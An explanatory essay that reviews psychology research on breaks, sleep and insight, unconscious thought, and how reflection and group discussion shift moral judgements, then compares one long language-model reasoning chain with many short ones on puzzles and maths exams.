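*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), a meta-analysis by Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod, combined 117 studies. On average, a break raised performance by 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who took a break did better than about 63% of those who didn't. Breaks helped most on tasks that ask for many different ideas, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, with an average gain of 0.65 standard deviations. They helped less on puzzles with a single hidden answer. People gained more if they had worked longer on the problem before the break,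 and less if they filled the break with demanding work.

A newer meta-analysis of creative tasks found a similar effect. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 195 results from 52 studies and found an average gain of 0.39. *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) reported that people became more creative if their minds wandered during a break, but Murray and colleagues (2024) found no evidence for this in two studies with 443 people.

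Extra people can also raise a score. If two people work separately and someone picks the better result, that result will average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for one person. Adding a second thinker raises the score more than the average break does, and using three thinkers (0.85) raises it more than a break does on the tasks where breaks help most. This holds only if somebody can tell which result is better, which is often hard in ethics. A break also takes no extra work, and both thinkers could take one.

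### Sleeping on a hidden rule

Sleep might help insight more than an ordinary break does, since the brain keeps processing recent memories during the night. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments on this question. Ullrich Wagner and colleagues published the best known of them in 2004.

Participants saw a string of eight digits, each of them 1, 4 or 9, and had to reduce it to one digit. They compared the first two digits. If these were the same, they wrote that digit down, and if not, they wrote down the remaining one of 1, 4 and 9. They then compared what they had written with the next digit in the string, and so on to the end. The string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 gives 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and finally 9.

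Nobody told the participants that the last three results always repeated the previous three in reverse order. The second result therefore always matched the final one, so anyone who noticed could stop after two steps. People who found the shortcut reduced their time per string from about nine seconds to just over two.

Three groups of 22 people practised on 90 strings, took an eight-hour break, and then worked on 300 more. Thirteen people (59%) found the rule in the group that slept through the break, compared with five (23%) in the group that stayed awake all night and five in the group that took its break during the day.

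Wagner and colleagues also tested people who had slept normally but had not practised the task the evening before. Five of those 20 found the rule (25%), about the same proportion as in the groups that stayed awake. A night's sleep seems to have helped only people who had already practised the task.

More people could still have made up for the missing sleep. If each person who stays awake has a 23% chance of finding the rule, the chance that at least one person in a team of four finds it is 64%, slightly better than a single sleeper's. Whoever found it could explain it to the others in one sentence, and they could check it on the next string.

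### Studies that found no benefit from sleep

Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) asked 77 people to explain ten magic tricks from videos and solve three well-known puzzles. One puzzle was to join nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which is possible only if the lines run outside the square.

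Two groups made a first attempt, slept or stayed awake for three hours, and then tried again. Two other groups slept or stayed awake first and then made both attempts back to back. On the second attempt, each group worked out between 19% and 22% of the tricks it had missed the first time. Neither sleep nor the break improved results on the tricks or the puzzles.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit. Schönauer and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but would have needed more than 750 people to detect one as small as their data suggest. The first attempts were also short, at 30 seconds for a trick and at most a minute for a puzzle, so many participants may not have had time to get properly stuck. Schönauer and colleagues add that Wagner and colleagues found a lower success rate after sleep in a later study of their own.

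Two other studies also found no gain from sleep. *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving* (Brodt, Pöhlchen and colleagues, 2018) found that time away from a problem helped, but sleep did not. *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* used problems without a single right answer, which are probably the closest of all these tasks to moral questions. People who napped produced solutions that were no better and no more creative than those of people who stayed awake. A full night's sleep might have helped more, since most of the studies that found a benefit used overnight sleep.

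### Light sleep or deeper sleep

If sleep helps, researchers don't agree on which part of it matters. Sleep begins with a drowsy stage called N1, then deepens into N2. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux et al., 2021) used the number task with a short rest in the middle. People who drifted into N1 for about a minute did far better than people who stayed awake, and people who went on into N2 did worst.

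Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, tried to confirm this with a different task. Participants watched clouds of moving dots and learned by trial and error which of two keys to press. At first the right key depended only on the dots' direction of motion, which was often very hard to see. After 350 trials, the dots' colour also began to indicate the right key. Participants weren't told about the change, but anyone who noticed it could answer almost perfectly. The participants then rested in a dark room for 20 minutes before continuing.

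| Share who found the hidden rule after the rest | Stayed awake | N1 only | Reached N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Löwe and colleagues | 10 of 18 (56%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Löwe and colleagues predicted beforehand that N1 sleep would help and N2 would not. They found almost the reverse, although the difference between their N1 and N2 groups was small enough to be chance. They suggest that the two tasks may depend on different kinds of learning. Both studies formed their groups by who happened to fall asleep, and people who fall asleep easily may differ from the others in ways that also affect the results. The groups were also small, so chance could explain part of either pattern.

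### Unconscious thought

In 2004, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that people make complicated choices better if they stop consciously thinking about them, because unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought. If he were right, long chains of explicit reasoning might be a poor way for people or AIs to answer complicated moral questions.

In his experiments, people read a long list of facts about several flats or cars. Some then thought about the options for a few minutes while others did an unrelated puzzle, and everyone chose the one they thought was best. Across six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of those who had done a puzzle chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had thought it over.

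In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 399 students, under the conditions that supporters had said should produce a strong effect. Each student saw 48 facts about four options, one every two and a half seconds. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, and the next best had six. Students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after a puzzle and 58.2% of the time after thinking, a difference well within chance. The researchers calculated that this result was about eight times more likely if the effect doesn't exist than if it does.

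They also gathered 61 results from comparable experiments, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four favoured thinking, and 45 showed no clear difference. The twelve came from small studies, whose results vary a lot by chance. The average effect was 0.15 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.02 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also found no significant benefit for doctors making medical decisions. According to Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022), a blog post on the reliability of this research, researchers have published fewer studies of the theory since 2011, but other papers cite it more often each year.

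Thinking longer didn't help in this experiment either. Students with unlimited time took 23 seconds on average to decide, and those who had to think for three minutes did no better. While thinking, the students could see only the names and pictures of the options, so after half a minute they had probably gone over everything they remembered.

### Forgetting a wrong approach

*The incubation effect of creative thinking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sorts the main explanations of incubation into three groups. During a break, people may forget wrong approaches, related ideas and outside cues may come to mind, or the mind may keep working on the problem unconsciously. Research on sleep adds the possibility that the brain reorganises its memories. Each explanation has different consequences for AI systems.

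Many puzzles are hard because people start with a false assumption and can't let go of it, which psychologists call fixation. Suppose matchsticks form the equation VIII = VI − II, and the solver may move only one match to make it true. Someone who assumes that only the numerals can change will keep failing. The solution is to move a match from the equals sign to the minus sign, which gives VIII − VI = II.

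In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda gave people word puzzles with misleading clues, then later had them retry the ones they hadn't solved. People solved more of these after a delay, and the delay helped more if they were in a new setting that didn't remind them of the clues. Smith argues in a review chapter that the word "incubation" is misleading, because it suggests unconscious work when a break may only give the wrong ideas time to fade. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2016) expected people to do better if they switched between several problems in short sessions, since continuous work keeps bringing the same wrong ideas back to mind.

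If this explanation is right, an AI system doesn't need to wait. A language model that has written ten pages based on a false assumption processes those pages again with each sentence it adds, but its operators can give the original question to a new copy that has never seen them. Suppose one starting approach in ten leads to the answer, and a thinker never abandons the approach she starts with. Thinking ten times as long leaves her chance of success at 10%, while the chance that at least one of ten fresh copies succeeds is 65%.

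A fresh copy also lacks everything useful in the ten pages. If the operators give it a summary, they may pass on the false assumption too, as the programmers in Ought's relay passed on a faulty line of code. A fresh copy also still has every assumption the model picked up in training, just as a million copies of Aristotle would still have accepted slavery after a rest.

### Related ideas and chance cues

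Another explanation is that an unsolved puzzle may continue to activate related ideas while people do something else, until one becomes strong enough to notice. In a common type of word puzzle, for example, the solver has to find a word that goes with "dust", "cereal" and "fish" (the answer is "bowl"), and each of the three may activate words linked to it during a break. Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod (2012), in *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult*, reasoned that if sleep works this way, it should help most when the answer is only weakly linked to the clues, and they found that it helped only with the harder puzzles. Schönauer and colleagues accept that sleep may help with this sort of task but doubt that it helps people drop a false assumption, as the nine-dot puzzle requires.

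A search for related ideas is easy to divide. One copy of an AI could list a thousand words that go with "dust", two more could do the same for "cereal" and "fish", and a fourth could look for a word on all three lists. To help decide whether anyone may own a digital mind, thousands of copies could each compare ownership with a different relationship, such as employment, guardianship or keeping a pet. Someone would then have to judge which comparisons were useful, and that might take much longer than finding them.

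Time away from a problem also exposes people to hints by chance. Someone who is stuck on a question about promises might overhear an argument on a train that suggests an answer. Suppose one page in 100,000 contains a useful hint, and she reads or hears the equivalent of 100 new pages a day. She would wait nearly three years for a hint, on average. A million copies of an AI could each read a different page with the question in mind, and about ten of them would find a hint straight away. They would need to wait only for hints that don't exist yet, such as the evidence from the first court case about a digital mind.

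### Replaying and reorganising memories

Parallel breadth would help least if the last explanation is right. During sleep, the brain reactivates, or replays, memories of recent experience, and many researchers think this gradually integrates them with what the person already knows. Lewis, Knoblich and Poe (2018), in *How Memory Replay in Sleep Boosts Creative Problem-Solving*, propose that replay during non-REM sleep, which includes N1 and N2, could draw general rules out of many separate memories, and that replay during REM sleep could form new connections between them.

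In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (2019), 57 people worked on puzzles in the evening while a different sound played with each one. The researchers then played the sounds for half of the unsolved puzzles while the participants slept, to influence what their brains replayed. In the morning, the participants solved more of those puzzles than of the other unsolved ones.

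Löwe and colleagues doubt that replay explains their own result. Sleepers who had worked out the rule by replaying the task should have known it on waking, but people in such studies often need more practice before they notice it. Löwe and colleagues suggest instead that sleep weakens connections in the brain and leaves a "cleaner slate" for learning. They compare this to regularisation, a machine-learning technique that keeps a neural network's connection strengths small so that it doesn't fit its training examples too closely. In their earlier simulations, simple networks with some regularisation improved suddenly after a delay, much as people do during an insight. Too much or too little regularisation made this less likely. They call the link to sleep speculative, and nobody has established that connections weaken during this kind of sleep.

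On either account, people need to have learned something before sleep can help, which fits the finding that a night's sleep didn't help people who hadn't practised. A fresh AI copy has no experience of a new question to reorganise. Most language models also keep their connection strengths fixed while they answer questions, so whatever they work out survives only as text. To imitate sleep, developers would need to retrain a model on a record of its own work, or have it reread the record and rewrite its notes.

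Much of that processing could run in parallel, since different copies can reread different parts of the record, and the operators could fork the improved system afterwards. But if each day's learning builds on what the night before reorganised, the days and nights must happen in sequence. Ten years of human reflection include about 3,650 nights. An AI system running at a thousand times human speed would cover them in under four days and would need the equivalent of a night's sleep about every 86 seconds.

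In 2025 Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested "sleep-time compute", in which a language model studies background material before anyone asks about it and writes down conclusions that may be useful later. On maths problems adapted for the test, the model then needed about a fifth as much computation to answer equally well. The model was working ahead, like the parallel workers that prepared answers to questions that had not come up yet, and its connection strengths did not change. The test measured savings on problems that such models can already solve, so it doesn't show whether a model that reorganises a long record of its own thinking would reach insights that fresh copies miss.

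### Time away from a moral question

None of the tasks described so far was a moral question, but two other studies used moral dilemmas. In 2010 Jaap Ham and Kees van den Bos applied Dijksterhuis's method to one and reported that people who had been doing something else before answering were more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of a greater number. Nobody can say whether their answers were better. In 2007 William Killgore and colleagues found that people who had gone 53 hours without sleep took longer to decide emotionally difficult dilemmas. Their study tested the effects of exhaustion, so it doesn't show whether sleeping on a dilemma leads to a better answer.

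An incubation experiment on a moral question would be just as hard to interpret. Someone who feels less strongly about eating octopus after a month away from the question may have got over a prejudice or forgotten a good argument.

The mother in Murdoch's example had a long break from her daughter-in-law because the couple had emigrated. Perhaps her irritation faded. If so, a friend who had never been irritated could have reached the fairer view on the first day, provided the mother described the young woman accurately. But the mother may instead have reached it by reinterpreting hundreds of small memories, which a friend could not have done without having those memories. A copy of the mother would have them, along with the jealousy that had shaped them.

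## What longer reflection and discussion do to people's moral views

Someone's answer to a moral question may change over a month, whether or not they spend it thinking about the question. The case for long serial reflection assumes that people who think longer reach different and usually better views. Psychologists have tested small versions of this assumption by making people think for longer, comparing philosophers with other people, and letting groups discuss moral questions.

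These researchers can't check moral views against known correct answers, so they look for other signs of improvement. One is consistency, or treating cases alike unless they differ in a way that matters. Another is stability, or giving the same answer when only the wording or order of the questions changes. They also test whether strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and whether people come to agree with one another or with experts. Someone could pass all these tests and still be wrong. Some of the experiments measure none of these signs and record only which way people's answers moved.

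### Two minutes with an argument

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported that a little time helps people tell good moral arguments from bad ones. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex, then read either a strong or a weak argument that the pair did nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it tends to produce unhealthy children, so the disgust is a poor guide when the couple uses contraception. The weak argument was that the act added to the love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had extra time to think before answering.

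Later researchers could not reproduce this. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered attempts with Czech students, both with larger samples than the original. Students either answered at once or had two minutes to think. In the first attempt, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument did very slightly better, equally so with and without the two minutes. The effect may not exist, or it may depend on who takes part and how researchers run the test.

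Paxton, Ungar and Greene also gave people arithmetic problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who solved more of them were then more willing to accept harm to one person to save several. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing such effects too. Even if the effect were reliable, it would show only which answers reflective people prefer, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree about whether those answers were better.

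### Thinking about reasons

Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five might care about the rule against killing, care little about how many people die, or simply dislike acting. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski used a method that separates these possibilities. Participants judged 48 dilemmas that varied in whether acting did more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required the action.

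The method, called the CNI model, treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C* the person goes by the consequences. If not, then with probability *N* she follows the norm. If she does neither, she chooses inaction with probability *I*. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the chance that she accepts the action is

*C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × (1 − *I*).

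If *C* is 0.2, *N* is 0.3 and *I* is 0.5, she accepts the forbidden action 48% of the time. If *N* rises to 0.5, this falls to 40%, while her acceptance of a beneficial action that a norm requires rises from 72% to 80%. By fitting the three numbers to people's answers across all the dilemmas, researchers can distinguish a growing respect for norms from a growing reluctance to act.

In three experiments, with final samples of 165, 249 and 503 people, some participants had to think about reasons for their answers and others had to go with their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. Their preference for acting rose in the first experiment, fell in the second and did not change in the third. Another group in the third experiment thought carefully about their intuitions and showed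 no similar rise in sensitivity to norms.

How long people thought did not explain the result, so what they thought about seems to have mattered more. This is a difficulty for any plan that measures moral reflection in thinker-years. The researchers did not control which reasons people considered, or test whether the reflective answers were more stable or would persuade anyone else.

### Delays, payments and dialogue

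Philosophers often defend their use of imaginary cases by saying that untrained people's quick answers don't count, because only careful reflection reveals what someone really thinks. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence in five experiments with just over 1,800 people. The cases concerned knowledge and language, not morals. In one, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Nearly all philosophers say that she doesn't know the time, but many other people say that she does.

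Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making people reflect. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, some expected double pay for a correct answer, some knew they would have to explain their answer, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. Only two of 18 comparisons with people who had no such prompt showed a sign of change. Both came from a repeat of the clock case, where the promise of money and the demand for reasons moved people away from the philosophers' answer, though only the effect of money was clearly larger than chance. People who chose to take longer gave much the same answers as those who answered quickly.

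The experiments measured agreement with experts and would probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but not a small one. Kneer and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only a "thin" kind of reflection, meaning attention and effort. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has argued that real reflection takes a conversation in which someone varies the examples, draws out implications and asks for reasons.

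Kauppinen's distinction is close to the one between time and serial depth. A person who has to wait 40 seconds may just repeat her first thought, which adds time but no new step. In a conversation, each question depends on the last answer, so ten questions make a chain of at least ten steps. The experiments with delays therefore provide little evidence about depth. They also provide little evidence about long periods of reflection, since a working year of 2,000 hours is 60,000 times as long as a two-minute delay.

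### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Professional philosophers have done years of moral reasoning, so their answers give some indication of what long practice achieves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether such practice makes moral judgement more stable. In one case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In a second, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In a third, pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into its path.

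People tend to judge the switch less harshly than the other two cases, but their judgment of it depends on which case they see first. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order swayed philosophers about as much as other people. A larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch and one of the other two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, the switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

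| Who answered | Rated the two cases the same when the switch came first | Rated them the same when the switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics (either pair) | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers (either pair) | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' larger swing could be due to chance, because only about a hundred of them took part. But no kind of expertise that Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied reduced the effect. It was no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases.

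Wording also swayed the philosophers. In one scenario a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. Among non-philosophers, 83% and 43% did. Some psychologists think these answers might be reasonable, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who saw both wordings should then have answered each as people usually do, but their second answers moved towards what the first wording had suggested.

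Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each trolley case as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds against 49 on the first. They treated the two cases as equivalent less often (39% against 54%), so reflection changed their views here. But the order of the cases affected their answers as much as it affected the other participants'.

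Evidence about principles is more mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The 2015 study found almost no difference (59% and 62%), but the choice of case did influence a different principle. When asked about harming one person to help several, 32% of philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case said it was better to do the harm face to face than from a distance, compared with 22% of those who had seen the push. Reflective equilibrium includes letting judgements about cases shape principles, but here chance determined which case each philosopher saw.

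*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports later studies confirming that the order of cases affects philosophers' judgments. If this effect persists when people think for longer, a reasoner who works through a thousand cases in sequence may end up with a theory that depends on where she began, as in Thagard and Verbeurgt's example of someone who considers the weaker hypothesis first. Copies of the reasoner working in parallel could easily expose this problem by taking the cases in different orders and comparing results, but they would still have to work out which order, if any, had led to the right answer.

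These results don't show that years of reflection are useless. The philosophers spent a minute or two on each case, and they weren't randomly assigned to study philosophy, so the study can't show how they would have answered without it. The findings surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They still suspect that people with enough expertise, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on trolley cases, would give the same answers whatever the order of the cases.

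The PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020, give a rough view of philosophers' opinions over a longer period. In 2009, 68% accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley to kill one person instead of five, and in 2020, 63% did. The second survey reached a much wider group of philosophers, so the difference may reflect who answered rather than any change of mind. Following the same people would remove that problem, but it could still be unclear whether their answers changed because they had learned something or because their views were unstable.

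### What groups accept

In a moral discussion, each speaker responds to the last, so several people's reasoning forms one chain. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, had groups of four or five people judge dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit the greatest number. Each person answered privately before and after the group agreed on an answer. The groups accepted the rule-breaking more readily than their members had alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, report a shift in the same direction among groups of language models.

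Afterwards, the human participants' private answers did not differ significantly from those they gave before. They had agreed to judgements they did not hold, which Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami interpret as conformity. Discussion also left people less stressed by the dilemmas. If moral reflection should lead to views that people endorse, a consensus like this fails, because the members stopped supporting it once they answered alone.

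A group might accept more harm than an individual because it cares more about outcomes, cares less about rules or is less reluctant to act. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a preprint, separates these explanations in much the same way as Ng and colleagues did. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to norms and no more willing to act. Reflecting on reasons mainly raised people's sensitivity to norms. The two findings come from different experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive, but extra thinking may shift moral views in different directions depending on whether people do it alone or together.

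Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that found no utilitarian shift. People judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again, rating how acceptable each option was and how strongly morality required it. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had. This looks like a compromise, because someone who thinks the trolley must be diverted and someone who thinks it must not be can agree that either choice is permissible. Group judgements also tended to move further towards the majority's initial view, and this time members' later private judgements did change.

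It is hard to say whether any of these groups judged better than their members, because there is no answer key. In Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, she and her co-author Sofia Bonicalzi place moral judgment between solving an equation, where anyone can check the group's answer, and picking the winner of a beauty contest, where there is nothing to check. People discussing morals at least give reasons and appeal to facts.

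### Agreement in two minutes

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) measured agreement directly at live events in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Participants heard four scenarios on divisive subjects, including an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. Each person rated the action from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and said how confident they were. Between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. They then formed groups of three, talked for at most two minutes, and either wrote down a shared rating or recorded that they couldn't agree. Afterward, everyone gave a private rating again.

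Groups agreed less often when their members started further apart. Groups with evenly spaced opinions agreed more often than groups with two similar members and one outlier, particularly when the person in the middle was confident and the people at the extremes were not. The reverse would be expected if a simple majority had been deciding. The middle person also had the most influence on the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

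Agreement in these groups reflected changes in private opinion. When a group reached consensus, the private rating of the person at one extreme moved towards the initial view of the person at the other, but the two extremes had no detectable influence on each other in groups that didn't agree. Talking did not reliably make people more moderate. The average opinion in a group became more extreme in 41% of debates and less extreme in 43%, although the moves towards the middle were larger (1.5 points against 1.1). For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, so a group that adopts the middle person's view of 9 ends up further from the centre than it began.

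Such effects make agreement a weak sign of progress. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on moral questions, but these groups converged more often when someone with a view in the middle was confident in it, which would help them agree whether or not that view was right. If someone who favoured milder slavery had won over both a slaveholder and an abolitionist, all three would have agreed on a view that was wrong. Two minutes is enough to learn what the others think but hardly enough to test their reasons, and an abolitionist might need months to change a slaveholder's mind.

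## AI models: one long line of thought against many short ones

Researchers can easily have a language model think about a question at length, run as many copies as they like from the same starting point, and count how much thinking each copy does. They can therefore compare one long line of thought with many short ones that add up to the same total work. With people, experimenters can hardly ask for a month of discussion, and they can never run the same person twice from the same starting point.

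### Two ways to spend a budget

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. The text it writes while reasoning is its chain of thought. Suppose a user can pay for 24,576 tokens. One copy of the model could write them all in a single chain, or six copies could write 4,096 each. The single chain can be six times as deep, but at 100 tokens a second it takes about four minutes, while the six short ones, running at the same time, take 41 seconds.

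Six chains may produce different answers. Majority voting picks the most common one. A selector, which may be another model or an ordinary program, picks the answer with the best reasoning. Other methods mix depth and breadth, for example by letting a chain branch and then continuing only the promising branches. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) argue that the best balance depends on the model's ability, the difficulty of the task and the available computing power.

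One long chain of thought takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because in the usual kind of model the computation grows with the square of a chain's length. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Let Me Think!* and ask whether the extra depth is ever worth the added computation.

### Two islands

The test is a puzzle about two islands with identical road networks. A traveller starts in a town on one island and has two possible destinations, one on her island and the other at the matching spot on the other island. The model sees a shuffled list of roads, each joining two numbered towns, and has to say which destination she can reach. Guessing is right half the time.

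Mirtaheri and colleagues prove, given one assumption, that a vote among very short chains fails on this puzzle. Each chain has a fixed length, however large the map, while the number of chains may grow as any fixed power of the number of towns. There are arbitrarily large maps on which such a vote does hardly better than a coin toss. A single chain solves every map if its length can grow as a power of the number of towns.

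The proof relies on a model's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it writes its next token. A fixed-depth circuit of logic gates can closely imitate a fixed-length chain from such a model. A majority vote adds only one more layer of gates, so a fixed-depth circuit can imitate the whole panel too. If the panel could solve every map, circuits of this kind could work out which points in any network are connected. Most complexity theorists believe they can't (a conjecture written L ⊄ TC⁰), but nobody has proved it.

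The theorem covers an extreme case, since real chains of thought get longer on harder problems. The puzzle is also not inherently serial, because parallel workers who read one another's notes can solve it in a few rounds, using methods like the pointer doubling that shortened a long trail of links. Voters fail here because they exchange nothing until they finish.

### Too short to find the way

To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each step of a chain can look up one town and learn which towns are next to it. They consider this a plausible simplification but have not proved that models work this way.

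Suppose each island has a single road running through 100 towns. A traveller who starts at one end can follow it to the other with 99 look-ups. With 49 or fewer, her chance of being right is exactly 50%. The towns along each road form 50 neighbouring pairs, so 49 look-ups must leave at least one pair unexamined at the same place on both islands, and the two roads could swap there without her knowing. A vote among a million travellers with 49 look-ups each would still do no better than chance.

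On their second kind of map, even a chain long enough to reach the destination can fail. A series of junctions leads to the destination, with two roads from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. Nobody can tell which road is shorter without travelling along them. A chain with only enough look-ups for the shortest route must guess right at every junction. If it takes a longer road, it runs out of look-ups and can only guess the destination.

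| Junctions | Best chance that one chain finds the shortest route | Votes needed to be right two-thirds of the time | Chains needed if a selector can recognise a complete route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 190 | 13 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 195,000 | 415 |
| 20 | 1 in about a million | 204 billion | 425,000 |

A single chain three times as long as the shortest route always succeeds, because it has room to take every wrong turning and still finish. The selector needs far fewer chains than the vote, since one complete route is enough, however many other chains guessed wrong. But the number it needs also grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

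Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small models on similar maps with dead ends added. One model, trained on records of full searches that included wrong turnings, found a valid route on every five-stage map. A second, trained on routes with the wrong turnings removed, succeeded 11% of the time. A third, trained only on shortest routes, never succeeded. The second and third models usually couldn't recover from a wrong turning. When the researchers retrained the second kind of model on its own correct answers, its success on three-stage maps rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. Its chains grew longer, and it turned back from dead ends more often, although its original training had included no examples of doing so.

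Three larger models, each with about 32 billion parameters, also needed long chains. None did better than guessing until its chain reached roughly a thousand tokens, some of which described its plan, and voting across chains helped little below that length. In the small model trained on full searches, lengthening a chain was a better use of tokens than adding more chains at every total token budget. Across their experiments, though, Mirtaheri and colleagues see diminishing returns to length, and they conclude that adding chains becomes more effective once each is long enough.

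### The same budget on exam questions

Maps are artificial, so other researchers have compared depth and breadth on examinations. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five openly available models on two American mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the parallel setup, three, six or nine copies of a model each wrote up to 4,096 tokens, and their answers were put to a vote. In the sequential setup, one copy wrote up to 4,096 tokens, was told to check its reasoning for errors, and continued for the same number of rounds. The answers from each round were also put to a vote.

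The sequential arrangement did better in 43 of 45 combinations of model, test and budget, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The largest gap was 76.7% against 30.0%. Voting rules that gave more weight to later rounds also did better than those that favoured earlier ones, which suggests that reviewing the work improved it.

The method exaggerates the case for depth in at least one way. A chain that hits the limit of 4,096 tokens before reaching an answer contributes nothing to a vote, whereas the sequential copy can continue from where it stopped. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) reports that other reasoning models' chains averaged between about 9,600 and 18,600 tokens on the same two competitions. The sequential lead averaged about 19 points on the competitions and 4.5 on the science questions,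 which are multiple-choice, so a model can guess. Much of the lead may therefore come from letting chains finish.

The samples were also small. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Sharma and Chopra used a single random seed. Their tables are also inconsistent in places. For one model with six rounds, the main table gives 66.7% on the 2024 competition, but a second table, which compares seven ways of combining the rounds, gives at most 56.7%. The lower figure would turn a ten-point win into a tie. These weaknesses probably don't change the direction of the result, but they may change its size.

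When Sharma and Chopra had a model write jokes, independent copies of it covered a wider range of subjects, while successive revisions used a richer vocabulary. If moral inquiry needs unfamiliar principles as well as careful arguments, independent copies may be the better way to find the principles.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to think for roughly as many tokens as the user asks, rewarding correct answers and penalising it for missing the requested length. With the same total number of tokens, voting among shorter chains was almost always worse than one longer chain, though voting still added more than ten points in some cases. They too ran the voting test with only one seed.

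### Keeping a running total

Very long tasks add another difficulty, because a single slip can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

A model that is right 99% of the time manages about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time manages 693.

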